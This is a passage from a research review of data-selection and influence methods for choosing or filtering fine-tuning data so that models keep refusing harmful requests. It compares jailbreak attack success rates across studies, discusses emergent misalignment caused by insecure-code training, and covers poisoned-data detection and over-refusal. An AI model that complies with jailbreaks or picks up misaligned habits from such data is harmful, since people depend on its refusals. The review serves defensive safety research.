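The studies agree on refusal, the one behaviour they have in common. Rosser and Lee removed examples that teach a model to refuse, and refusals became rarer. Reddy and colleagues removed examples that weaken refusals, and attacks succeeded less often. The failures in the OLMo experiment concern style and opinion, which the safety studies didn't measure. The OLMo results therefore don't show that filtering can't protect refusals, and the SafeTulu results don't show that it can remove every unwanted habit.

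An example with invented numbers shows why behaviours might differ in this way. Suppose that a set of training examples pushes a model towards some behaviour with a total strength of 100 units. If every example contributes equally, removing 10% of them takes away 10 units, whatever the ranking. If the top 10% contribute half of the total, removing the examples that a good ranking identifies takes away 50. But if 5 units are enough to bring out the behaviour in full, the model will still show it after either removal. A ranking can beat chance only when the effect is concentrated in some of the examples and the rest aren't enough to produce the behaviour. Refusal meets the second condition, since training on coding problems alone didn't produce it, but most of the OLMo behaviours don't, since that training was enough to produce them.

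The starting model also matters. In the Alpaca and Dolly experiments, the models already refused nearly all harmful requests, and the filter was meant to keep fine-tuning from undoing this. Random samples of 100 examples did much less damage than the 100 top-ranked ones, so the harm was concentrated in the top-ranked examples. Rosser and Lee instead started from a model that wasn't yet an assistant and tried to stop it from acquiring habits that come with becoming one. Preventing those habits completely might have required preventing the model from becoming an assistant.

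Differences between the scores probably explain less. Rosser and Lee's only gradient method, EK-FAC, barely beat random removal even on their financial mixture, and they didn't try anything like SafeTulu's clustered targets. But their probe and LLM judge worked very well on that mixture and still failed on the broad behaviours. Their judge was also told to look for indirect influence, whereas the SafeTulu judge looked only for unsafe content.

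Small effects would have been hard to detect in the OLMo experiment. For a behaviour that appears in about half of the answers, the difference between two models on 100 questions has a standard error of about 7 points. That is as large as SafeTulu's advantage over random removal on Olmo 2 1B, and far larger than LARF's median improvement. The fine-tuned model's answers added more noise, because only 49% were usable as an assistant's, compared with 98% for the published OLMo 3. The experiment therefore rules out large advantages over random removal for most of these behaviours, but not advantages as small as those in the better-controlled safety studies.

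Testing each method in the other's setting would distinguish between the remaining explanations. If filtering with SafeTulu's score also failed to reduce bold text or the liberal lean in OLMo 3, the likely cause would be the nature of the behaviour. If Rosser and Lee's probe, trained on compliance and applied to Tulu 3, lowered attack success as much as SafeTulu did, a developer could get the same protection without computing gradients.

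## Keeping a small scored subset, compared with random choice

Deleting the worst-ranked fifth of a pool leaves most of the data, so a poor ranking can do only limited damage. Keeping only a few per cent is a harder test, because the ranking then determines almost all of the training data. Random choice is also a strong baseline, because a random sample has roughly the same mix of topics and styles as the pool. The top of a ranking can be full of near-duplicates, which is one reason why the highest-scoring examples can be less useful as a set than randomly chosen ones.

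### General instruction tuning

Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, ran an unusually large comparison of data selection methods. They collected 5.8 million examples from the sources of Tulu 2, a public fine-tuning set. In one experiment, each method picked 10,000 examples for a single task, either from the whole pool or from a sample of 200,000, and they trained Llama 2 7B on those examples. They did this for each of seven tasks, including school mathematics, coding and chat. In another experiment, each method picked 326,000 examples for all seven tasks at once. Methods that need a target set got 8 to 500 target examples per task.

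The method that did best, RDS+, uses activations. It represents a text of L tokens by a weighted average of the model's final-layer activations hᵢ:

e = Σ wᵢ hᵢ, with wᵢ = i / (1 + 2 + … + L)

The method gives later tokens more weight because their activations reflect more of the text. It then goes through the target examples in turn, selecting for each one the remaining pool example with the highest cosine similarity to it. The table shows average benchmark scores.

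| Method | 10,000 from 200,000 | 10,000 from 5.8 million | 326,000 from 5.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40.9 | 40.7 | 44.5 |
| Random, balanced across sources | 42.2 | 41.1 | 47.5 |
| RDS+ | 46.4 | 50.5 | 50.9 |
| GTR text embeddings | 42.1 | 46.4 | 48.0 |
| NV text embeddings | 42.7 | 41.6 | 45.3 |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 44.2 | not run | not run |
| Medium loss | 39.4 | 38.9 | 41.3 |
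| IFD | 38.7 | 35.8 | 35.7 |
| Highest loss | 34.2 | 30.4 | 36.6 |

The difficulty scores did worse than balanced random selection in every column, and their results were worse with the larger pool. This is probably because 10,000 examples are the top 5% of the small pool but the top 0.17% of the large one, and text with such high loss is more likely to be garbled or odd. At the largest budget in the table, only RDS+ and the GTR embeddings beat balanced random selection, the GTR embeddings by half a point.

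RDS+ outperformed balanced random selection at every budget up to 2.5 million examples. With 326,000 examples it did about as well as training on the whole pool, and with more than a million it did better. More than half of its advantage over random selection at 326,000 came from school mathematics, where it scored 35.2 and random selection scored 21.8. It did slightly worse than random selection on general knowledge. The random selection scores are averages over three runs, each with a fresh sample, while the other methods were run once each.

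Gaining this advantage also takes a lot of compute. For a model with N parameters, a pool of P examples and a selection of D, Ivison and colleagues estimate that selection with RDS+ takes 2 × 2,048 × 2NP operations and training takes 2 × 2,048 × 6ND. Selection therefore takes P/(3D) times as much compute as training. Picking 10,000 examples from the full pool takes about 190 times as much compute as training on them. For 326,000 examples the ratio is about 6, so the compute used to select and train on them would be enough to train on 2.3 million random examples. RDS+ was worth the extra compute only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more. LESS computes gradients for the pool at three checkpoints, which took too much compute for Ivison and colleagues to run it on the full pool.

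None of the seven tasks tested refusal. When the team repeated the experiment with the sources of Tulu 3, selecting 939,000 examples with each method, RDS+ averaged 76.1 and balanced random selection averaged 74.7. About 5.7% of that pool came from safety datasets, compared with 11.8% of the official Tulu 3 mixture. An ordinary random selection would therefore have halved the share of safety data relative to the official mixture without affecting these benchmarks.

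The method of combining scores for different targets also affects the results. When Ivison and colleagues averaged the similarity scores across tasks instead of picking examples for each task in turn, RDS+ fell from 50.9 to 47.9. Mathematics examples had higher similarities than chat examples, so they dominated the average. A developer who adds refusals to a mixed target set could have the same problem.

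### Finding good examples and finding bad ones

A score that is good at finding examples to delete can still be poor at finding examples to keep. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) tested both uses on preference data, in which people marked the better of two responses. Developers use such data to train a reward model, which then grades a chatbot's responses during further training. The test used about 8,500 pairs of short summaries, a 1-billion-parameter model, and a target set of 100 held-out pairs.

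Removing the 10% of pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything. This beat removing a random 10%, but the gain over full training was not statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. Using gradient similarity to choose which harmful pairs to remove worked about as well as removing pairs at random, but gradient similarity was much better than influence functions at finding the most helpful pairs. Removing the top 30% by gradient similarity reduced accuracy to chance, while removing the top 30% by influence left it at about 56%. The two rankings agreed strongly on the most harmful pairs but hardly at all on the most helpful ones.

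Fein and Aranguiz-Dias suggest that curvature matters more for harmful examples because these examples contradict the rest of the data. This is speculation based on one small dataset. They did not repeat the training runs or study safety or over-refusal.

### Choosing which refusals to add

Developers who fine-tune a chat model often mix in some safety examples so that it keeps refusing harmful requests. The number they can add is limited, partly because too many make the model refuse harmless requests as well. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (Pham, Thalanki and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled comparison of ways to choose these examples. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca examples mixed with 50 to 1,000 examples from a safety set of 2,483.

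They compared random choice with choosing equal numbers of examples from each category of harm, as labeled by a language model. They also tried choosing only refusals of harmful requests, and choosing the refusals closest to the average text of their category. The table shows attack success rates on SALAD-Bench, with confidence intervals where they repeated the selection.

| Selection | 50 added | 150 added | 250 added | 1,000 added |
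|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50.73 ± 2.48% | 27.39 ± 3.67% | 14.36 ± 2.13% | 7.12 ± 0.88% |
| Balanced by category | 49.49 ± 1.84% | 23.40 ± 1.08% | 13.32 ± 1.94% | 6.37 ± 0.61% |
| Balanced, refusals only | 46.94 ± 1.61% | 20.39 ± 2.95% | 11.87 ± 1.49% | 6.25 ± 0.73% |
| Most typical refusals | 46.29% | 21.21% | 13.05% | 6.67% |

Balancing the categories and keeping only refusals lowered attack success by about 7 points more than random choice at 150 examples, and by less than a point more at 1,000. Going from 150 to 250 random examples lowered it by 13 points, nearly twice the largest gain from balanced refusals at any fixed size. Picking refusals by their similarity to labelled examples of each harm beat random choice by 14 points at 100 examples, but by only 1 point at 150. Picking them by similarity to the category average gave no clear benefit over simple balancing, and at 350 examples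 it did worse than random choice (15.18% attack success against 10.54%). Pham and colleagues found that adding too many safety examples increased over-refusal, so a method that works well with few examples has some value.

This method ignores what the model can already do. A refusal that the model would have given anyway probably teaches it little. *DataRx* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), from the team that also developed DataShield, tested this idea by dividing harmful prompts into those that a model already refused and those that it answered unsafely. The team gave every prompt the same one-sentence refusal as its training response, so the wording of the refusals can't explain any difference in results. In all three models they tried, training on the prompts that the model had answered unsafely led to lower attack success than training on those it had already refused.

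Their score, DataRx, turns this into a ranking. It first measures how much a prompt x with a response y resembles a refusal inside the model. This measure, R(x, y), is LARF's score with the sign reversed, so that refusals score high, and averaged over all layers instead of taken from one. The score is then the gap between the reference refusal and what the model says now:

score = R(x, y_reference) − R(x, y_model)

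Two of the team's examples show why the second term matters. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the reference refusal had an R of 0.140 and the model's own answer, which contained harmful suggestions, had −0.100, so the score was 0.240. For a question about robbing the Louvre, the reference refusal had 0.148 and the model's own answer, which was already a refusal, had 0.172, so the score was −0.024. Ranking by the reference refusal alone would have put the Louvre example slightly ahead.

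In an ablation with the 100 highest-ranked examples, adding the second term lowered average attack success on Mistral 7B from 4.67% to 1.76% with refusals from the Aegis dataset, and from 45.36% to 40.22% with refusals from BeaverTails. The averages also fell for Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on both datasets. The ablation tested two versions of the score against each other, so it doesn't show how either compares with random choice.

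The main experiment includes random sets of equal size. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on seven ordinary tasks, such as mathematics and translation, with one safety example per hundred task examples. The table gives attack success averaged over the tasks and three safety benchmarks.

| Model and safety data | None added | Random | Balanced refusals | DataRx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Aegis | 20.24% | 7.50% | 6.04% | 4.31% |
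| Qwen 2.5 7B, Aegis | 19.06% | 13.77% | 5.65% | 4.64% |
| Mistral 7B, Aegis | 78.75% | 37.77% | 32.90% | 29.96% |
| Llama 3 8B, BeaverTails | 20.24% | 59.23% | 27.89% | 13.70% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, BeaverTails | 19.06% | 50.08% | 22.65% | 12.29% |
| Mistral 7B, BeaverTails | 78.75% | 88.31% | 71.72% | 62.43% |

Random examples from BeaverTails made the models less safe than adding nothing, probably because some of the dataset's responses comply with harmful requests. DataRx considers only refusals, so much of its lead over random choice on BeaverTails comes from leaving out those responses. The balanced refusals chosen by Pham and colleagues' method are the fairer control. DataRx's lead over them is smaller, at 1 to 3 points on Aegis and 9 to 14 on BeaverTails.

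Choosing examples by a bad ranking can be far worse than choosing them at random. Training on the longest responses in Aegis left Llama 3 with an average attack success rate of 53.74%, compared with 7.50% for a random subset of the same size. Zhang and colleagues report no repeated runs. They also give two different averages for DataRx with Llama 3 and BeaverTails, 13.70% and 17.19%, although both are well below the figure for balanced refusals. They measured over-refusal only in the tests with mathematics data, where it generally rose as attack success fell.

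### Seven hundred examples instead of forty thousand

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at every token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose and stayed high while the model reasoned about a harmful request, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer, which they call the refusal cliff.

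Their selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, scores each training prompt by how far the refusal probability drops from its highest point during the reasoning to its value at the end. They took the 700 highest-scoring examples from a safety set of about 40,000 and fine-tuned two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives attack success for the 8B model, then the 7B model.

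| Training data | Examples | JailbreakBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 0 | 32.0%, 31.2% | 19.0%, 38.0% |
| Full set | about 40,000 | 2.5%, 1.0% | 2.0%, 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0%, 2.5% | 5.2%, 2.4% |
| LLM judge | 5,616 | 4.0%, 1.5% | 6.5%, 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-judge | 700 | 5.0%, 3.0% | 6.0%, 6.0% |

Training on the 700 examples removed most of the harmful behaviour, and the models lost slightly less accuracy on general knowledge questions than those trained on the larger sets. But attack success was still two to six times as high as after training on the full set. The experiment can't show whether the improvement came from the ranking or just from a small amount of safety training, because every comparison set is at least eight times as large. Yin and colleagues report no random set of 700, no repeated runs and no test of over-refusal. In Pham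 and colleagues' experiment, on a different model, training on 500 random examples reduced attack success to 8.70%, so a random 700 might have done well here too.

The Cliff-as-a-judge score can also miss important examples when the model doesn't detect harm. If the model detects that a request for malware is harmful, I might be 0.9 and I′ 0.2, giving a score of 0.7 and a high rank. If it doesn't detect that some rarer kind of request is harmful, I and I′ might both be 0.1, giving a score of 0. Cliff-as-a-judge would then leave out the refusals that the model most needs to learn. DataRx should be less prone to this, because any harmful answer lowers its second term, whether or not the model detected the harm.

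*DE-Venus* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a large reduction in safety training, this time with reinforcement learning. The training mixture was meant to teach refusal of jailbreaks, and the researchers kept 989 of its 3,225 mathematics and instruction-following examples. Results on safety tests stayed within 0.5% of those from the full data, and training took about 200 steps instead of 600 to 800. However, those 3,225 examples made up only 11.46% of the mixture, and the researchers left the rest unchanged, including the refusal examples. They also did not compare their selection with a random one. The result is evidence that a developer can cut non-refusal data without losing refusals, but it does not show which refusal examples to keep.

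### Choosing safety data that survives later training

Unlike a developer who adds refusals during fine-tuning, a company that releases a chat model chooses the safety data before customers train the model on something else. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked whether safety examples that resemble the later data protect the model better or worse. They hypothesized that refusals learned from a narrow range of texts are easily lost when the model trains on more texts of the same kind.

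The researchers trained Llama 2 and Gemma 2 base models on general conversations plus 1,000 or 5,000 examples from a set of 7,774 harmful prompts with refusals. They selected the examples whose activations were most similar to those of the later fine-tuning data, the least similar examples, or a random subset. They then fine-tuned the models on one of four datasets and measured how often the models gave unsafe responses.

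The least similar examples preserved safety best. The paper reports a difference of up to 10.33 points, but that compares the least similar subset with the most similar one rather than a random one. One such case is Llama 2 13B with 5,000 safety examples, after training on dialogue summaries. The model gave unsafe responses 80.33% of the time with the most similar subset, 76.33% with the random one and 70.00% with the least similar. With all 7,774 examples the rate was 53.33%, so the size of the safety set mattered more than the ranking.

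Without any additional defence, the least similar subset beat the random one in 30 of 32 comparisons across four models, four datasets and two subset sizes, tying in one and losing in one. The median advantage was 3 percentage points. Nearly all of the rates are multiples of a third of a point, which suggests 300 test prompts. With that many prompts, the difference between two rates of around 70% has a standard error of nearly 4 points, so most of the individual wins could be noise. The consistency is better evidence, but the comparisons aren't independent, because Hsiung and colleagues seem to have used the same random subset for all four datasets for each model and size. They report no repeated runs with fresh random subsets and no test of over-refusal.

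### What a low average can hide

All of these safety results are averages over many kinds of harm. If category c makes up a share w_c of the test prompts and the model complies with a share a_c of them, the attack success rate is

A = Σ w_c a_c

The 5.0% that Cliff-as-a-judge reached on JailbreakBench could come from a model that complies with one request in twenty, whatever the subject, or from a model that always complies in one category making up a twentieth of the prompts and refuses everything else. These two models would pose very different risks.

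Small training sets make such gaps more likely. If 1% of the available refusals concern some rare harm, a random set of 100 has about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of including none of them. A new random draw would probably include at least one, but a fixed ranking that puts these refusals low will leave them out every time. Balancing by category prevents this only for harms that have their own label. A model may still refuse requests from a missing category, since learning to refuse one kind of request can teach it to refuse another, but this needs to be tested.

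Benchmarks often have too few prompts in a category for that test. If a benchmark of 400 prompts has five on the rare harm, failing all five adds only 1.25 points to the average. DataRx's improvement from 4.67% to 1.76% is more than twice as large, so a model could improve that much overall while losing all its refusals in one category. Even refusing all five prompts is weak evidence that the model is safe in that category, because a model that complies with 30% of such requests has a 17% chance of refusing all five.

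When Zhang and colleagues increased the proportion of Aegis examples in the mathematics fine-tuning data, attack success fell at first, then rose again in some cases. They suggest that the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk, so the model overfitted to those kinds.

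## How rankings change when the model, target set or data pool changes

A developer who adopts a published score rarely has the same model, target set and data pool as the researchers who tested it. The pool changes when the developer uses a score that worked on general conversations to rank maths problems. The target set changes when the developer swaps in examples of a different unwanted behaviour. The model changes when the developer computes scores on a small model and then trains a larger one, or trains the scored model further. Any of these changes can weaken a ranking until it is no better than chance. In a few experiments the order reversed, so a filter would have deleted the safer examples and kept the more harmful ones.

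### A new data pool

The clearest reversal comes from He and colleagues, whose activation score worked well on Alpaca but failed on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems. For the GSM8K test, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 examples from each end of the ranking. The table gives attack success rates, with standard deviations over five runs where the paper includes them.

| 100 examples from GSM8K | Attack success |
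|---|---|
| Activation score, top | 18.3% |
| Activation score, bottom | 47.3% |
| Gradient score, top | 53.4 ± 4.0% |
| Gradient score, bottom | 19.4 ± 16.0% |
| Random | 41.0 ± 17.5% |

Removing the examples with the highest activation scores would have left the more harmful ones in the training set. The gradient score's top 100 examples still did more damage than its bottom 100, by more than four standard errors. Compared with a random 100, the top 100 did only 12 points more damage, about one and a half standard errors, and the bottom 100 did 22 points less. On this pool, the gradient score was therefore somewhat better at finding safe examples than harmful ones.

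He et al. attribute the reversal to the use of activations, which represent an example but not the update it causes. On Alpaca, similarity in activations happened to match similarity in updates. The top picks there were all lists, and training on lists does weaken refusals. Maths problems vary much less in format, so the similarity in activations has to come from something else, which may have nothing to do with safety.

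The comparison is confounded, though, because the gradient score subtracts an example's similarity to safe answers and the activation score does not. Without that subtraction, the gradient score also ranked Dolly in the wrong order. The missing subtraction could therefore explain the GSM8K reversal just as well as the use of activations. LARF, an activation score that does subtract similarity to refusals, had almost no benefit on a set of maths problems in Li and colleagues' removal test, but it did no harm.

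Even when the ranking stays the same, a cut-off chosen on one data pool may not suit another. He et al. measured the cosine similarity between the gradients of ordinary data and those of harmful answers. It averaged −0.04 for random instruction examples, 0.05 for lists and 0.01 for GSM8K maths problems. A rule that deletes everything above zero would therefore keep the typical instruction example but delete the typical maths problem.

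### A new target set

Modest changes to the target set seem to affect filtering only slightly. Paulo and colleagues scored bad-advice examples against a model's answers to 44 questions about everyday problems, the model's worldview, and safety. Filtering worked as well with half of the questions as targets as with all of them, and targets from one group of questions transferred reasonably well to the others.

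*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compares refusal-related influence scores for 200 training examples under different sets of test prompts. Two sets of harmful prompts, one of them rebalanced between classes, gave rankings with a correlation of 0.862 and shared 40 of their top 50 examples. The ranking from a set that mixed harmful and harmless prompts had lower correlations with these two, from 0.627 to 0.721. But its scores separated refusals from harmless answers in the training data by 0.72 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 to 0.25 for the harmful-only sets. The lower correlations therefore do not mean the mixed set's ranking was worse, since separating refusals from harmless answers matters most to someone trying to keep refusals.

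Changing the type of harm had a larger effect. When He and colleagues replaced their ten requests about illegal activities with ten about hate speech, attack success after training on the top 100 Alpaca examples fell from 66.5% to 40.2%. For the bottom 100, it rose from 3.8% to 11.1%, close to the 13.0% for random examples. The top 100 still led to more successful attacks than the bottom 100, but 32 of them were now maths or unit-conversion questions, whereas the illegal-activity targets had tended to select lists. In a separate test, using five harmful targets instead of ten cut attack success for the top 100 from 54.8% to 17.1%.

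The largest failure described so far came from the wording of the targets, when Jiao and colleagues swapped curated unsafe answers for the model's own and EK-FAC fell to chance. A study from July 2026 shows that noise in the targets can also distort Data Shapley, and in a consistent direction. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, used a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new point by a vote among the k training examples closest to it. Its Shapley values are quick to compute exactly. The value of training example i is an average over the m validation points:

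φᵢ = (1/m) Σⱼ φᵢⱼ

Here φᵢⱼ is the example's contribution to classifying validation point j. It depends on whether the example has the right label and on how it ranks among the point's neighbours.

Shen and colleagues added random noise to the validation inputs but not to the training data. The average value fell, the values clustered nearer zero, and fewer of them were positive, because noise moves a validation point and changes the order of its nearest neighbours. Near the border between two classes, a small move can turn a helpful training example into a harmful one, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values move towards zero. Deep inside a class, the prediction stays the same, but the credit is less concentrated and fewer training examples end up with a positive total. In a test with two validation points, about 700 examples lost their positive values when both points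 were deep inside a class, compared with about 500 and 300 in the cases that involved border points.

If every score shrank by the same factor, the ranking would not change, but a fixed cut-off would delete different examples. A rule that deletes every example with a negative value would delete more of the pool if more values became negative. Shen and colleagues measured the spread of the values and the number of positive ones, but not how many examples changed rank. Some probably did, because the reshuffling doesn't affect all examples equally. Smaller gaps between scores also make it easier for other errors, such as the sampling error in ordinary Data Shapley estimates, to change the ranking.

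Their correction divides the validation points into border and interior groups by how mixed the labels of their five nearest training examples are. It stretches each group's scores back to the spread they had with clean validation data, then adds a constant to restore the share of positive values. This brought the score distributions much closer to the originals on synthetic data and six real classification datasets. However, the correction needs the clean scores, so a developer who has only a noisy target set could not apply it directly. No one has repeated the experiment with fine-tuned language models. In a safety target set, the nearest equivalent to border points is probably borderline requests, such as how to kill a computer process.

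### Scores designed for a change of domain

Some valuation methods try to anticipate that a model will face different inputs after training. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Eigen-Value*, add a term to an existing score that rewards examples for making the training data more evenly spread. They start from an upper limit on the loss in a new domain:

L_new ≤ L_old + (√d · λ_max + √(d² − d)) / λ_min

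L_old is the loss on data like the training set, and d is the number of input features. λ_max and λ_min are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the inputs' covariance matrix, which measure how much the data varies along its widest and narrowest directions. If the data barely varies in some direction, λ_min is tiny and the limit is loose. This makes sense because the model has had little chance to learn that direction's effect, and a new domain might vary widely along it.

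Removing example x from a set of n changes λ_min by approximately −(u·x)²/n, where u is the narrowest direction. An example that extends far in this direction is valuable because removing it would loosen the limit. The same formula gives the change in λ_max when u is the widest direction, but the effect on the score is the opposite, because removing an example that extends far in that direction tightens the limit. The eigenvalues need to be calculated only once for the whole dataset, and the extra work took less than a second for 2,000 examples.

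Choi and colleagues assume that the inputs change but the correct label for each input does not, and that each feature varies equally in both domains. The first assumption fails if a developer changes which requests a model should refuse. The method conveniently needs no data from the new domain, but the added term is therefore the same whether that domain consists of medical questions or requests for malware.

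Researchers tested Eigen-Value, a term added to existing data-importance scores, by training logistic regressions on numerical representations of images and product reviews. They removed the half of the data with the highest scores, trained on the rest, and measured accuracy in another domain. A larger drop in accuracy means that the removed examples were more useful. Adding Eigen-Value increased the drop in all 24 combinations of three existing scores and eight target datasets, by 0.15 to 26 points, with a median of about 1.5. In another test, they scored 200 images five times, keeping 180 and replacing the other 20 each time. The rankings of the 180 images stayed stable under Eigen-Value, but under Deviation, an earlier method designed for the worst-case domain, they varied almost as much as random rankings would.

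Zhu, Prashant and colleagues (2025), in *KAIROS*, compare datasets directly instead of relying on a trained model. They use a similarity function k and a small, trusted reference set:

s(x) = average of k(x, r) over the reference set − average of k(x, z) over the rest of the pool

The first term of the score approximates how much the distance between the pool and the reference set would grow if example x were removed. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares average similarities within and between two datasets. A second term, with a weight of only 0.03, lowers the score of an example whose label disagrees with a classifier trained on the reference set.

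Because of the subtraction, an example's score depends on what else is in the pool. Suppose two examples have a similarity of 1 if they are of the same kind and 0 otherwise. An example's score is then the share of its kind in the reference set minus the share in the pool. If refusals make up 10% of the reference set and 5% of the pool, each refusal scores 0.05. If the developer merges in a safety dataset that raises their share of the pool to 15%, each scores −0.05, although its text has not changed. The lower score is sensible if the reference set contains the right proportion of refusals. A reference set taken from ordinary customer conversations would probably contain too few, and the method would then treat refusals as surplus.

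Zhu and colleagues mostly used 10,000 training examples and 300 reference examples, and corrupted some of the training data. KAIROS was the best of five methods at finding noisy inputs or wrong labels in six of eight cases and second in the other two. It also did well at finding poisoned data in four attacks, one of them aimed at language-model fine-tuning. It needed only 30 reference examples to reach a detection accuracy of 0.77 on noisy film reviews, while LAVA, which uses a different distance, needed 9,000. But all these tests measured how well the methods find corrupted data, and none moved the model to a new domain. For language models, the evidence on changing domains is only indirect. For example, *Concept Influence* found that probe scores, which take little compute, still work well when the domains align.

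### A different model

Reddy and colleagues used emergent misalignment to test how much a gradient ranking depends on the model. They asked questions unrelated to programming of two models that other researchers had fine-tuned on insecure code, Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B and Mistral Small 24B. They used the answers that Claude 5 Opus judged clearly misaligned as the target set. They scored 6,000 insecure code examples and 6,000 closely matched secure ones by their average gradient similarity to those answers, and computed the AUC for ranking insecure code higher. They repeated the test with the versions of both models from before the insecure-code training, and with each model's gradients on the other model's answers.

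| Model used for gradients | Source of the harmful answers | AUC after insecure-code training | AUC before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.865 | 0.431 |
| Mistral | Qwen | 0.832 | 0.502 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.604 | 0.552 |
| Qwen | Mistral | 0.247 | 0.535 |

The "before" column matters most for prevention. A developer who wants to filter data before training has only the original model, and on the original Mistral the secure code ranked slightly higher than the insecure code. With 6,000 examples of each kind, the standard error from sampling them is only about 0.005, so chance in which examples were tested doesn't explain the 0.431. The choice of target answers adds uncertainty that the paper doesn't measure. The scores linked the insecure code to the target answers only after fine-tuning had damaged the model. A developer could fine-tune once, compute the scores on the damaged model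 and then start again with the filtered data, but this would take roughly twice as much training.

The last row shows a much stronger reversal. Its AUC of 0.247 means that secure code outranked insecure code about three times in four. Mistral's own gradients on Mistral's answers gave the best result in the table, so those answers are informative. Qwen doesn't fail on all targets either, since its gradients on its own answers gave 0.604. The failure comes from combining Qwen's gradients with Mistral's answers, and nobody could have predicted it from either model's results alone.

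Using a larger scoring model didn't reliably improve the AUC. In the original Qwen 2.5 Coder models, it rose from 0.507 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.590 at 14 billion, then fell to 0.552 at 32 billion.

These results seem to conflict with SafeTulu, where scores from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model lowered attack success in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reddy and colleagues suggest that the path from insecure code to general malice is indirect, and so depends more on the particular model and its state than ordinary weakening of refusals does. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed. The code test required scores that could separate near-identical programs, while SafeTulu removed a fifth of a very varied pool, for which a roughly correct ranking could still be useful. SafeTulu did not score the pool with the larger models' own gradients, so it is unknown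 how much protection was lost by using the small model's scores. It also tried only one target set.

He et al. ranked the examples in Alpaca using Llama 2 7B Chat and trained three other models on the same 100 examples. They found that the rankings transferred to these models too, but with a smaller advantage.

| Model trained | Random 100 | Top 100 by activations | Top 100 by gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
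| Llama 2 7B (also used for scoring) | 13.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28.8% | 71.8% | 61.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.9% | 57.0% | 43.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 34.2% | 49.3% | 48.8% |

The gradient score beat random selection by 54 points on the scoring model, 33 on a larger model from the same family, and 15 on Gemma. Gemma was trained with a lower learning rate, which may explain some of the drop. None of the three models had its own ranking for comparison.

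Paulo and colleagues tested whether influence scores from one model work for another. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on bad career advice, after which it gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing the 20% of examples with the most influence on OLMo lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the least raised it to almost 55%. When they used scores from Qwen or Llama models instead, the gap between these two rates was usually smaller. Tests on other models showed the same trend, even within a model family. Scores from Qwen 2.5 14B produced only half as large a gap on Qwen 2.5 7B as the 7B model's own scores did.

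The rankings also differed between models. For bad car advice, the correlation between different models' rankings was mostly 0.3 to 0.6, and for career and educational advice it was sometimes negative. Rankings from two training runs of the same model with different random seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, so random variation explains only part of the difference between models.

Using another model's scores isn't always a disadvantage. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) used influence scores from OLMo 2 1B to choose which examples to rewrite before training three other models. This changed behaviour more than the trained model's own ranking in some cases and less in others, depending on the model, the training stage and whether the examples came from the top or bottom of the ranking. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) found that a stand-in model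 with a similar architecture gave scores of similar quality, while one with a different architecture could give much worse scores even at a comparable size. That fits the better transfer from Llama 2 7B to 13B, but not the results for OLMo, Qwen and Llama, which showed no pattern by model family.

### Later stages of training

The insecure-code results show that a ranking can change when the same model trains further. This matters for developers who fine-tune in several stages, because the examples they select at one stage affect the model they start from at the next. In *The Long-Term Effects of Data Selection in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yang, Zeng and Yang (2026) describe how a selection can look best now and cause problems later. They argue that two selections can improve the current task equally but differ in how much they help or hinder the next one, which is similar to the argument Zeng and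 colleagues made about refusal.

Their main experiment trains a model in stages on general instructions, maths, code, reasoning and safety, with each method keeping 25% of the data. Early learning measures how quickly the model improves at the start of the next stage, and forgetting measures the average drop from its best scores on earlier stages.

| Selection method | Current stage | Early learning, next stage | Forgetting |
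|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 58.2 | 0.61 | 4.8 |
| Highest loss | 61.9 | 0.54 | 8.6 |
| Gradient | 62.4 | 0.52 | 9.4 |
| Quality rating | 61.1 | 0.57 | 7.5 |
| Diversity | 59.5 | 0.63 | 4.3 |

The gradient method came first on the current stage and last on both of the other measures. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the method choosing a narrow set of examples whose gradients pointed in similar directions. The effect was strongest when the next stage had little in common with the current one, as when code or safety followed maths. When neighbouring stages shared many skills, the loss and gradient methods could help later learning.

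These numbers deserve little weight. The paper doesn't name its model, lists its datasets only as candidates, and attributes the main results to "LoRA-style adaptation dynamics", so it is hard to tell how closely they reflect real fine-tuning. LoRA reduces the compute needed for fine-tuning by training only a small set of added weights. The safety stage tests truthfulness and robustness but doesn't measure refusals or attack success. The argument holds without these numbers, and it gives developers a reason to test refusals again after every stage.

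### How to detect a reversed ranking

The check that takes the least compute requires no training. A developer can score a few hundred matched pairs in which one version is known to be worse, such as a harmful request answered with compliance and with a refusal, and compute the AUC. A value well below 0.5 is a warning. These pairs are easy to rank, though, so a score could pass and still misrank harmless-looking data. A harder version, based on the list experiment by He and colleagues, would pair ordinary answers with the same answers rewritten as lists. If lists also weaken refusals in the developer's own model, a reliable score should rank the list versions higher.

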